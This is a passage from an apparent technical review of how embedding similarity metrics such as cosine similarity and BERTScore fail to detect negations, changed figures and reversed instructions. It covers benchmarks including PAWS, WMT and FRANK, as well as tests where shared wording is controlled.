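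A developer choosing a model is more likely to look at MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which combines tests of search, classification, clustering and other tasks. Of these 29 models, cde-small-v1 ranked first on MTEB but 19th on the edited sentences, while sentence-t5-large ranked 16th on MTEB. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some models did well on both, such as bge-base-en-v1.5, which came third on the edits and fourth on MTEB. A high MTEB rank is therefore a weak sign that a model will detect small changes of meaning.

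### Negation in high-ranking models

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, looked at negation in open models that had done well on MTEB. In one example, people rated the similarity between the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of nine models nevertheless scored a negated version of the original headline as more similar to it than the paraphrase was. The gap was widest for gte-base-en-v1.5, which gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. The ninth model, multilingual-e5, gave both 0.95.

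The polar bear example is worse than average. Cao took thousands of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and made a negated version of each first sentence by adding or removing a negation. Cao then compared the first sentence's cosine similarity to its negated version with its similarity to the second sentence in the pair. For pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, the second sentence, a paraphrase, was closer than the negated version 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negated version was closer 52% of the time. Cao concludes that these models treat a negated sentence as roughly similar to the original because they give topic and sentence structure more weight than the "not".

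In long sentences, a negation can have even less effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SONAR, a multilingual embedding model. A sentence of over 40 words from US federal regulations states that "additional funding may be available" for grants to Fulbright scholars. Changing this to "may not be available" left the cosine with the original at 0.98. Changing it to "may very well be available" lowered the cosine to 0.96, so the harmless edit moved the vector further than the reversal did. The harmless edit added two words and the reversal only one, which may account for some of the difference. This single example doesn't show how often this happens with SONAR.

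Another experiment by Kersting and colleagues, meant to check SONAR's stability, suggests a similar problem with numbers. They added slight random noise to the vectors of two sentences about the costs of a regulation and decoded the result ten times. The decoded sentences kept nearly all of the original meaning, including an estimate of $29 million. But all ten versions got the original range of "$7.7 to $87 million" wrong, giving, for example, "$77–$87 million" or "$7.7 million to $8.7 million". Sentences with quite different figures may therefore have vectors that are very close together. But Kersting and colleagues don't show what the decoder produces without noise, so some of these mistakes could come from the decoder.

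*Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), SONAR's successor, tries to teach such distinctions directly. It uses a language model to write up to five hard negatives for each training sentence. For example, "Tonight will be long" is paired with "Tonight may not be long" and "Tomorrow will be short". It is also paired with "Tonight will not be short", which means almost the same as the original. If many negatives are like this, the model could learn to treat "not" as a sign of difference even where the meaning is unchanged.

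In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) compared harmless edits with reversals of the same length by inserting either an article, such as "the", or "not" at random places in English and Dutch sentences. They measured how much the two sets of cosine similarities overlapped, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for none. On short English web texts, LaBSE did best with an overlap of 0.36, while MPNET had 0.95. When longer sentences were included, LaBSE's overlap rose to 0.56, and that of GroNLP, a Dutch model, rose from 0.09 to 0.29 on the equivalent Dutch texts. Averaging token vectors would produce this increase.

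LaBSE's success here is consistent with its result on PAWS, since in both tests the correct alternative keeps most of the original's words. The figure for MPNET is less trustworthy because many of its cosines were close to −1, which would mean that one extra word had almost reversed the vector. Keuren and colleagues think MPNET is sensitive to the changed positions of the words, but a technical fault could also explain these values. A related model, all-mpnet-base-v2, ranked eighth of 29 in Li and colleagues' test.

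### Comparing numbers by cosine

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well 13 embedding models match 1,000 synthetic financial questions to their answers. A typical question is "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" (the P/E ratio is a company's share price divided by its earnings per share). The right answer gives a stock with a ratio of 220, and the wrong one is the same sentence with 180. A model succeeds if the right answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question. Half the questions ask for a number above a threshold and half for a number below it.

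Accuracy averaged 54% over all the models, when guessing would give 50%. Deng and colleagues repeated the test with the numbers in 17 other formats, some of which appear here:

| Numbers in the test | Average of 13 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 1 to 999 | 51.9% | 53.7% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| One digit, such as 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| Four digits, such as 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
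| Two decimal places, such as 8.67 | 51.1% | 53.8% (text-embedding-3-small) |
| Small decimals, such as 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% (NV-Embed-v2) |
| Percentages, such as 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |

Models did best when a number had only one significant digit. Deng and colleagues suspect that splitting longer numbers into tokens obscures their size, but writing the numbers as words, which largely avoids the splitting, helped only slightly.

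Averaged over all 18 formats, the scores ran from 50.5% for RoBERTa, an older encoder, to 58.5% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is built on a large language model. With 1,000 questions, chance can easily move a score by three points, so most of the differences on ordinary whole numbers mean little. Models built on large language models have a clearer advantage, scoring 56% against 51% for encoders. Training on financial text didn't help. Fin-E5, a version of e5-mistral-7b-instruct adapted to finance, scored 51.7% on the original questions, and the model it came from scored 51.5%.

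Models did much better on questions with "above" than on questions with "below". This would happen if a model tended to pick the larger number regardless of the wording, since it would then get most "above" questions right and most "below" questions wrong.

The task is harder than detecting a wrong number, because the question contains 200 and neither answer does. A model's embeddings have to reflect that 220 is above 200 and 180 is not, and this has to produce a difference between the two cosines. Comparing a summary with its source is usually easier, because a correct figure appears in both. Low accuracy in this test therefore doesn't prove that a model would miss a changed figure.

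Deng and colleagues tested changed figures more directly in a smaller experiment. They wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder's stake, one for each whole number from 1 to 1,000, and compared neighbouring versions using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The cosine similarities were all close to 1, and much closer than when the model received only the numbers. The rest of the sentence evidently dominates the vector. In the main task, most models also did better when the context was removed, leaving plain questions such as "Which number is above 200?"

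Near-identical documents cause the same trouble in search. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with ten groups of four documents, where documents in the same group differ only in details such as the year, the phase of a drug trial and the measured strength of the drug. The average cosine similarity within a group was 0.977. An embedding search put the right document first 20% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from the right group. The search could find the right group, but with only 40 documents in the test, its choice within the group was indistinguishable from guessing.

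### When missing an edit is useful

Fact-checkers often need a model that ignores small edits. For example, an article investigating the claim that Covid-19 is only as deadly as seasonal flu also answers a post saying that it is not as deadly. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embedding models still find the right fact-check after people alter a claim.

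They had GPT-4o rewrite claims from social media with typos, slang, negations, different names or another dialect, and then had it check that the original fact-check still applied. The models searched two collections, one of about 14,000 short verified claims and another of about 60,000 full articles. Magomere and colleagues scored them by mean average precision over the first 20 results. When a claim has a single right fact-check, it contributes 1 if that fact-check comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, with 0 if it is missing from the top 20. A single negation changed the scores by these numbers of percentage points:

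| Model | Short verified claims | Full articles |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | −27.2 | −16.7 |
| sentence-t5-base | −21.4 | −11.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | −1.2 | +0.9 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

The model that best rejected contradictions in *Sentence Smith* had the largest drop here. Magomere and colleagues suggest, as Chiang and colleagues do, that this is because the sentence-t5 models learned to treat contradictions as hard negatives. Further training on pairs of claims and fact-checks reduced sentence-t5-large's drop on full articles from 16.7 points to 7.2.

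A model's search results can stay stable even when its embeddings reflect the negation. NV-Embed-v2 found nearly all the right fact-checks in the smaller collection, so the right one probably scored well above the others. Its cosine with the claim could fall noticeably without any other fact-check ranking higher. A test of support has no such margin, because it compares the faulty text with a faithful one about the same subject.

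When GPT-4o replaced every name in a claim, NV-Embed-v2's score for finding full articles fell by 13.0 points, but its score for finding short verified claims fell by only 0.3. Magomere and colleagues suspect that changed names do more harm when the text to be found is long.

### Do larger and newer models do better?

Model size has no consistent effect. In Cao's polar bear example, the negation scored higher than the paraphrase by 0.06 with the small version of bge, 0.08 with the base version and 0.05 with the large one. Sentence-t5-large was more sensitive to negation than the smaller sentence-t5-base in both of Magomere and colleagues' collections, possibly because a larger model learns the distinctions in its training data more thoroughly. Chiang and colleagues found that larger T5 models handled typos better than smaller ones but treated synonyms much the same. One very small model remained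 insensitive to negation after training on paraphrases, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to learn the difference.

A newer, larger model can be worse at distinguishing small changes of meaning. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) compares CLAP with the newer WAVE-7B, two models that place sounds and descriptions in the same space. In WAVE-7B, changing a sound from present to absent moved the description's vector only 12% as far as replacing it with a different sound. Descriptions that differed only in which sound was absent had a similarity of 0.90 in WAVE-7B and 0.70 in CLAP. "Rain but no thunder" and "thunder but no rain" would be such a pair. Both results compare text vectors, so the problem arises before any audio is involved, but models built only for text may behave differently.

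Results also vary between encoders within a single study. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.440 to 0.815 for nine encoder configurations after balancing how much wording the texts share.

For the newest commercial and open models, general benchmarks are easier to find than tests of small edits. *Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data* (2026) tests Google's gemini-embedding-2 on material about companies' environmental and social records. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) includes Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, which Nvidia released in July 2026, in a comparison of searches that must combine several documents. A high score on either benchmark wouldn't show that a model can tell 2019 from 2020 in otherwise identical sentences. Anyone who wants to use one of these models to check summaries would have to test it on faithful rewordings and on near-copies with a wrong detail.

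## How shared wording distorts the tests

A similarity score can miss an error because the embeddings may barely change when the meaning does, or because they may change clearly while the score depends far more on how many words the two texts share. To tell these causes apart, a test needs sentence pairs in which the amount of shared wording doesn't predict the right answer, and most collections don't meet that condition.

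### Same words, different meaning

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is the best-known collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The researchers took questions from Quora and sentences from Wikipedia, and a program swapped words or names of the same kind within each one. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" became "flights from Florida to New York". The program kept a new sentence only if a language model rated it as natural English. Because swaps usually change the meaning, the researchers also made paraphrases of the Wikipedia sentences by translating them into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

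BERT, trained on ordinary Quora pairs to decide whether two questions mean the same, was right on 90.5% of other ordinary pairs but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs. About 31% of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that called every pair a paraphrase would have done about as well. BERT had learned nearly that rule from the ordinary pairs, because 80% of the roughly 1,000 that contain exactly the same words are paraphrases.

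Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% and left its accuracy on ordinary pairs at 90.5%. The same pairs raised accuracy on PAWS only from 29.0% to 30.0% for a simple model that represents a sentence by its words and pairs of adjacent words. More examples therefore helped only models that could represent sentence structure. BERT read both questions together in this test, so the result doesn't show that separately computed embeddings would improve as much.

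Zhang and colleagues, who introduced BERTScore, tested it on ordinary pairs and on PAWS without training it to detect paraphrases. Its F1 had an AUROC of 0.761 on ordinary pairs and 0.685 on PAWS, while BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527. BLEU measures only shared runs of words, so its 0.707 shows how well wording alone separates paraphrases from non-paraphrases in ordinary pairs. PAWS removes most of that help. BERTScore still did better than guessing on PAWS, so its vectors must contain some information about word order, but it scored a random non-paraphrase above a random paraphrase about 31% of the time.

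Zhang and colleagues list the trained classifiers in the same table and conclude that those trained only on ordinary pairs did worse than guessing on PAWS. BERT's figure there is 0.351, but they took it from the PAWS paper, which reports the area under a precision-recall curve, a different measure from the one used for BERTScore. Guessing gives about 0.31 on that measure instead of 0.5, so BERT was close to guessing. The different measures also mean that BERT's 0.831 after training on PAWS isn't comparable with BERTScore's 0.685.

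### Ordinary tests reward shared words

As with Quora's questions, non-paraphrases share fewer words than paraphrases in two other common collections, one of news sentences and one of tweets, according to *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022). In PAWS, paraphrases and non-paraphrases have similar overlap. A metric that only counted shared words would do fairly well on the news and tweet collections and could be mistaken for one that measures meaning.

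The usual similarity benchmarks also contain few near-copies. Chiang and colleagues measured shared words with ROUGE on a scale from 0 to 100. Pairs in two widely used benchmarks averaged 56 and 61, while the team's own pairs, which differ by about one word, averaged 93. *PTEB* (2025) used a language model to reword the texts in 20 benchmark datasets, and the embedding models' average score fell on 18 of them. The paper suggests that high-scoring models may rely partly on shared tokens, although any mistakes in the rewording would also lower scores.

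Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, used regression to estimate how far scores from BERTScore and similar metrics depend on meaning, syntax, word forms and shared words. Shared words substantially affected the scores of every metric tested. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that, in a follow-up test by Kaster and colleagues, non-paraphrases with many shared words tended to score higher than paraphrases with few.

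Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of shared wording in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. For each of 500 news articles, they had a language model write a text that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore scored this text at least as high as the real summary for 64% of the articles. The real summaries in this collection are short and heavily reworded, which makes the comparison especially hard.

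Even for single words, form can affect similarity more than meaning does. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared the internal representations of words in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. On average, the representations of one word used in two different senses were more similar than those of two synonyms.

Shared wording is a confounder because it affects the score and also tends to correlate with the property the test is supposed to measure. It makes metrics look better than they are on ordinary paraphrase sets, but worse than they are on tests that compare near-copies containing an error with faithful texts in different words.

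### Four versions of every sentence

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured how large the second effect can be. Reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, while restating it faithfully in new words changes most of them. In Frias's test texts, the share of words in common with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. A test that collects natural examples of both will contain this difference, even unintentionally. Frias's own first attempt to write balanced pairs by hand failed a check for this reason.

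The solution was a two-by-two design. Each original sentence has four variants, which combine the same or the opposite meaning with high or low overlap. Here is an invented example for the instruction "Never restart the server during a backup", with invented cosines:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | "Never reboot the server during a backup" (0.95) | "Wait until files have finished copying before you turn the machine off and on" (0.67) |
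| **Opposite meaning** | "Always restart the server during a backup" (0.90) | "Turn the machine off and on while files are still copying" (0.62) |

The cosines follow a simple rule, in which overlap is about 0.75 in the left column and 0.05 in the right:

cosine = 0.60 + 0.4 × overlap + 0.05 if the meaning is the same

Within each column, the faithful variant scores 0.05 higher than the reversed one. A metric with these scores gives every reversal a lower score than its faithful counterpart, so its AUROC within each column is 1. But a natural test compares only the reversed near-copy (0.90) with the faithful restatement (0.67), and on that test the same metric has an AUROC of 0.

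Frias wrote variants for ten originals in each of two tasks, which makes 80 pairs. One task was to tell whether two hypotheses differ, and the other was to tell whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Frias tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on both, for 18 results in all:

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reversed near-copies against faithful restatements | 0.000 in 13 of 18 results, at most 0.040 in the rest |
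| Same against opposite meaning, at the same level of overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| High against low overlap, with the same meaning relation | 0.975 to 1.000 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the results of 0.000, even with only ten originals. Randomly swapping the two labels within each original gives 1,024 possible arrangements, and only 2 of them would separate the labels perfectly in either direction. The 13 results aren't independent, though, because they all use the same few texts.

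All three comparisons used the same models and scoring and differed only in the choice of pairs, as in Hanna and Bojar's easy and hard settings. When overlap was equal, the models ranged from no better than guessing to fairly good. The two strongest, bge and mxbai, did best at telling a complete reversal from a paraphrase that shares as many words with the original, which is the contrast that matters most for near-copies. Their AUROCs on it were 0.79 to 0.90. Across all the configurations and both tasks, the models did clearly better than guessing on only 8 of 18 such contrasts.

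Holding overlap constant also overturned one of Frias's own conclusions. Under this control, the reversal moved the embedding more than the faithful change did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Without it, a natural reversal moved the embedding less than a full restatement in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3, which seemed to show that embeddings barely respond to reversals.

### Why one threshold isn't enough

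In the invented example, the best threshold lies halfway between the two scores in each column, at 0.925 for high overlap and 0.645 for low overlap. If the detector uses 0.925 for both columns, it catches both reversals but also flags the faithful restatement. If it uses 0.645 for both, it passes both faithful texts but misses the reversed near-copy. Either way, it classifies three of the four texts correctly, whereas a separate threshold for each column would get all four right. If the test contains only the reversed near-copy and the faithful restatement, no threshold can catch the first without also flagging the second.

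The real models behaved similarly. Frias found that the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between high and low overlap, with a median of 0.264. Using one threshold instead of two lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reversals caught and the share of faithful texts passed, and guessing gives 0.5.

The thresholds that developers use did worse. Frias collected five, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, from software and vendors' recommendations and applied each to every model and task. Balanced accuracy was between 0.450 and 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

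One problem is that the same similarity threshold can be stricter for one embedding model than for another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), a study of systems that reuse stored answers to similar questions, gives an example. For MiniLM, a small embedding model, the typical cosine similarity between a question and its nearest neighbour was about 0.55. For another model, gte-base, 0.55 was below the average for random pairs, so nearly any two questions would have counted as a match. The equivalent threshold for gte-base was 0.85. This mismatch is easy to correct, but similarity scores also shift with shared wording within a single model.

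### A check that passed everything

Frias also tested a check that was in real use, which flags a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, yet its cosine similarity to the original was 0.9608.

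On its own, the result of 0 out of 56 mostly shows that the threshold was far too low. The altered rewrites all scored at least 0.832, and the check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, which scored 0.869 to 0.993. But no other threshold would have helped much. Even one chosen using the correct answers had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58. This is consistent with the two-by-two test, where the check's embedding model had AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.440, about what guessing would give.

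Changed quantities and weakened obligations were harder to detect than negation. In the two sets of rewrites that Frias used, negated instructions had AUROCs of 0.433 and 0.442, slightly worse than guessing. Changed quantities and units had AUROCs of 0.160 and 0.067, so in the second set a faithful rewrite scored above one with a changed quantity or unit only about 7% of the time. Weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", had AUROCs of 0.000 and 0.125.

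### Three repairs

Frias tried three fixes on the same two sets. The first set has 26 altered rewrites and 5 faithful ones. The second has 30 altered and 10 faithful, and a language model wrote it in a separate session without seeing the first. Guessing scores 0.5 throughout, and the figures for the NLI model are AUROCs.

| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai, a stronger embedding model | 0.485 | 0.433 |
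| Combine the cosine with the share of common words | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an NLI model instead | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Switching models failed, as Frias expected, even though mxbai had done well at matched overlap. We would expect this from the invented example, because these rewrites vary in overlap and the cosine changes with it.

Frias had predicted that the second repair would work. It combined cosine and overlap in a formula fitted on the two-by-two pairs. Such a formula can correct for overlap only if overlap and meaning are related in the same way wherever it is used. Faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so a correction that suited the first set did not suit the second. A developer who tested only on the first set would have thought the problem was largely solved.

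The drop in the second repair's score may exaggerate the difference, since a few of the 5 or 10 faithful rewrites could change either figure considerably. The NLI model's result is even less conclusive. Its 95% confidence interval on the second set runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the method could be useful or useless.

### How far to trust the small test

The two-by-two test has only ten pairs in each cell for each task, and one annotator supplied the labels. One language model generated the texts, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions. Frias is the only author and works at Eigenforma, which publishes the testing tool recommended in the paper. The tool, the texts and the results are public, so others can repeat the work, but no independent group had done so when the paper appeared in August 2026.

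The much larger test by Chiang and colleagues also found differences between models when overlap was nearly equal, as it is when a synonym or an antonym replaces the same word. Results were worse in a large test of word order. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, selected 900 English pairs from a version of PAWS so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had the same average overlap. Most of the 19 embedding models had AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. They included models from the bge, e5 and gte families, which did fairly well in Frias's test.

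The two results are compatible because the edits differ. "Never" and "always" are different words with opposite meanings, and a model trained on contradictions can learn to give sentences containing them dissimilar vectors. In PAWS, the words are nearly the same and only their arrangement changes, which is much harder to detect from two separate vectors. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar contrast in two recent embedding models. Both were almost always right when the misleading sentence was about a different person, but performed poorly when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as "open pizza boxes" to "closed pizza boxes". But the correct paraphrase in that test often shared fewer words with the original than the misleading sentence did, so word overlap again accounts for part of the difficulty.

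Deng also asked whether the information is missing from the vectors or just hard to extract. Matching each token to the most similar one in the other sentence, as BERTScore does, gave AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.71 with several language models. A small neural network trained on 49,000 pairs reached 0.68 to 0.87 by comparing the same kind of token vectors, computed separately for each sentence. At least some of the information must therefore be in the vectors, even though cosine similarity captures little of it. When a language model read both sentences together, a simple classifier trained on its internal state with far fewer examples reached about 0.90 to 0.96.

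Deng then trained three embedding models on PAWS pairs, which raised their AUROCs to 0.87–0.93. So a single vector per sentence can capture much of this distinction. But the same training lowered their AUROCs on ordinary Quora questions with matched overlap from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74. This suggests that the models had learned what separates PAWS pairs more than how to compare meanings in general.

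### "Cannot see" and "cannot catch"

Whether an embedding metric detects a small error depends on the model and the kind of change. Embeddings can miss rearranged words, and the model in the check that Frias tested missed small errors. But several models separate reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both share the same number of words with the original. A test that compares only wrong near-copies with correct restatements can't distinguish a model that registers every reversal from one that registers none, because both can have an AUROC of 0.

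The claim that a fixed threshold cannot catch the error is better supported, provided the texts differ in how much they reword their sources. Even a model whose scores reflect every error would then need a different threshold for each level of overlap. The objection is weaker if a system's outputs all stay about equally close to their sources, because a threshold set for that model and writing style might work. Users would have to recheck the threshold whenever either changed.

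## What agreement with human ratings shows and leaves out

Researchers adopted BERTScore largely because its scores agreed with human ratings of translations. Those ratings measured overall quality, and the best-known results compare averages over thousands of sentences. A metric can match such averages almost perfectly and still miss a false detail in every text.

### Comparing systems and comparing sentences

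The main evidence on agreement with human ratings comes from WMT, a yearly machine translation contest that also tests metrics. In *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task* (2018), Ma, Bojar and Graham measure agreement in two ways. System-level correlation takes each translation system's average human rating and average metric score, and uses Pearson's correlation to measure how closely the two sets of averages follow a straight line. Segment-level correlation compares translations of the same sentence and measures how often the metric gives the higher score to the one people rate higher.

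Suppose four systems translate the same 1,000 sentences, and a change to the best system, D, makes it get one date wrong in every sentence. People take off 30 points out of 100 for each wrong date, but the metric doesn't react at all:

| System | Human average before | Human average after | Metric average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0.90 |
| B | 46 | 46 | 0.92 |
| C | 72 | 72 | 0.94 |
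| D | 98 | 68 | 0.96 |

The metric misses all 1,000 wrong dates and still ranks D first, yet the system-level correlation falls only from 1 to 0.92. If all four systems made such errors equally often and lost the same number of points for them, the correlation would stay at 1, because it depends only on the differences between systems.

### Near-perfect agreement on translations

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the 2018 contest, which covered 149 systems and 14 language pairs. These are the results for translations into English, using BERTScore's F1 score. The segment-level figures are Kendall correlations.

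| Translated from | Systems | BERTScore, system level | BLEU, system level | BERTScore, segment level | BLEU, segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 5 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.404 | 0.233 |
| German | 16 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.550 | 0.415 |
| Estonian | 14 | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.397 | 0.285 |
| Finnish | 9 | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.296 | 0.154 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Turkish | 5 | 0.499 | 0.657 | 0.292 | 0.145 |
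| Chinese | 14 | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.264 | 0.178 |

BLEU only counts shared runs of words, yet its system-level correlation with human ratings is at least 0.97 for every language except Turkish. A metric can therefore rank translation systems well without representing meaning. The Turkish results also show how unstable a correlation over five systems can be, since the correlation on the same translations was 0.791 for BERTScore's precision and 0.054 for its recall.

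The segment-level values are much lower. A Kendall correlation of 0.550 means that BERTScore gave the higher score to the translation human raters preferred in about 78% of pairs, and 0.264 means about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement comes from the raters, whose scores for a single sentence vary more than an average over thousands of sentences.

A metric can have a high system-level correlation with human ratings and still misrank similar systems. Zhang and colleagues built 10,000 artificial systems by mixing the translations of real ones, then repeatedly drew 100 of them and checked whether BERTScore picked the one with the highest human rating. It did so 82% of the time for German but only 18% of the time for Czech, even though its correlation with human ratings across the artificial Czech systems was 0.978.

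### What the raters judged

The raters in these contests scored how adequately a translation expressed the meaning of a reference translation. They didn't see the source text, according to *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019), so they didn't need to know both languages. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes the scale as a slider from 0 to 100. The organisers adjusted for strict and lenient raters, then averaged the scores for each system. In 2019 they typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system where enough raters were available.

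Nobody asked the raters whether a translation contained a false detail, so each rater decided how much a wrong date mattered. A clumsy but accurate sentence could get the same rating as a fluent one with the wrong year. A metric that agrees with these ratings therefore reflects a mix of fluency and accuracy.

The segment-level test can also leave out pairs of translations whose order depends on one detail. Most individual translations had too few ratings for a reliable score, so in 2019 the organisers compared only translations whose ratings were more than 25 points apart. Suppose every sentence in the example with four systems gets its system's average rating. The wrong dates leave D 4 points below C and 22 above B, so neither pair counts. The metric orders the remaining four pairs correctly and gets a perfect segment-level correlation of 1.

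A metric that agrees with human ratings of one quality doesn't necessarily agree with ratings of another. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), BERTScore agreed with human ratings better at the system level than the other metrics compared. Its average Kendall correlation was 0.73 for relevance and 0.59 for coherence when the reference summaries were written by a large language model. The study still used a separate tool to check factual consistency.

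Whole systems can also rank differently by similarity than by accuracy. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector work, ranks language models by BERTScore and by an automatic measure of factual correctness. Mistral Large 3 ranked 16th by BERTScore but first by factual correctness, and GPT-OSS 120B ranked 29th by BERTScore but second by factual correctness. Longer outputs tended to get lower BERTScores, while factual correctness was unrelated to length. Translations of the same sentence are usually about equally long, so the WMT results reveal little about this problem.

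### Ratings of factual accuracy

In a more relevant test, people judge whether the source supports each sentence. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected such judgments for 2,250 machine-written news summaries. Three people judged each sentence and classified any errors, and a summary's score was the average of its sentence judgments. The researchers compared these scores with BERTScore's similarity between each summary and its article.

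The summaries came from two datasets. Errors appeared in 43% of the CNN/DM summaries, which have about three sentences, and 92% of the XSum summaries, which have one. A metric could therefore seem to detect errors just by giving XSum summaries lower scores. To prevent this, Pagnoni and colleagues used partial correlations, which remove the differences between datasets and between summarization systems. This also removes the differences between systems that system-level correlation depends on.

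| Metric | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses only their ranks. FactCC is a classifier trained on artificial errors, and QAGS generates questions about a summary and compares answers from the summary with those from the article. BERTScore's precision did about as well as the best purpose-built checkers of the time. Precision did better than recall, as expected for a test that shouldn't penalise omissions. But all the correlations were low. A Pearson correlation of 0.27 means BERTScore accounts for about 7% of the remaining variation in the human scores.

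Pagnoni and colleagues then left out one broad category of error at a time to see how much each contributed to the correlation. BERTScore's correlation came mainly from statements that readers couldn't verify, because either the article lacked the information or the grammar made no sense. It did poorly on wrong names, actions, times, and places.

One of their examples suggests a reason. The faulty summary says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2014, but in the article 2014 is the year of the outbreak. Because the year appears in the article, it has a close match there, whereas an invented topic usually adds words that don't.

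These summaries came from systems built between about 2015 and 2020, some of which wrote garbled sentences that modern models rarely produce. If those sentences raised BERTScore's correlation with human ratings, the correlation might be lower on fluent text. *FRANK* can't show whether they did, but its breakdown by error type agrees with the controlled tests, in which BERTScore often missed wrong names and numbers.

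### When counting words works better

Embedding metrics don't always agree with people better than word counts do. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied "highlights", short promotional summaries that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions and reviews. They used 120 highlights, each with 19 to 22 usable judgments, and correlated each metric with the share of people who saw an error:

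| Metric | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| NLI model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Share of words also in the description | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| LaBSE sentence-embedding cosine | 0.12 |

BERTScore was the best of the six embedding methods Schmidtová and colleagues tried, and LaBSE came second. They explain that embedding similarity stays high because a highlight and its description share a theme, so small unsupported details barely change it. With 120 highlights, the difference between word overlap and BERTScore could be due to chance, but the difference between either of them and LaBSE is unlikely to be.

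The errors were probably of a kind that word overlap detects easily. One highlight mentions views across the Hudson River, but the description is of a hotel in Dubai. The description doesn't contain "Hudson", "Jersey" or "Liberty", so counting shared words reveals the problem. In a second set of highlights, crowd workers marked 20% as containing information that they couldn't check and 7% as contradicting the description. Hotel experts found no error in slightly over half of the marked passages they reviewed, so these annotations are unreliable, but they suggest that additions were more common than contradictions.

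Word overlap would do much worse on errors that reuse the description's words, such as swapped travel times. Schmidtová and colleagues also note that negation can easily mislead it. The study therefore shows that word overlap can be a useful baseline for detecting invented material, which is a different task from detecting small changes in copied text.

How well NLI matched human ratings also depended on the model. An older NLI model, DeBERTa, had a correlation of only 0.08 with those ratings because it gave near-certain predictions for almost every highlight, whether or not people saw an error.

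Legal answers gave a similar result. In *BenGER* (2026), human graders scored 45 solutions to German legal problems without knowing who or what had written them. Their grades correlated at 0.70 with BLEU and 0.68 with ROUGE but only 0.32 with sentence-embedding similarity. The embedding results were weak except for MoverScore, which matches token embeddings. The graders' rubric was based on the same reference solutions the metrics used, which helps explain why word-overlap metrics did well. Longer solutions also tended to get higher grades and higher word-overlap scores, but controlling for length didn't remove the correlation.

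### High scores without any input

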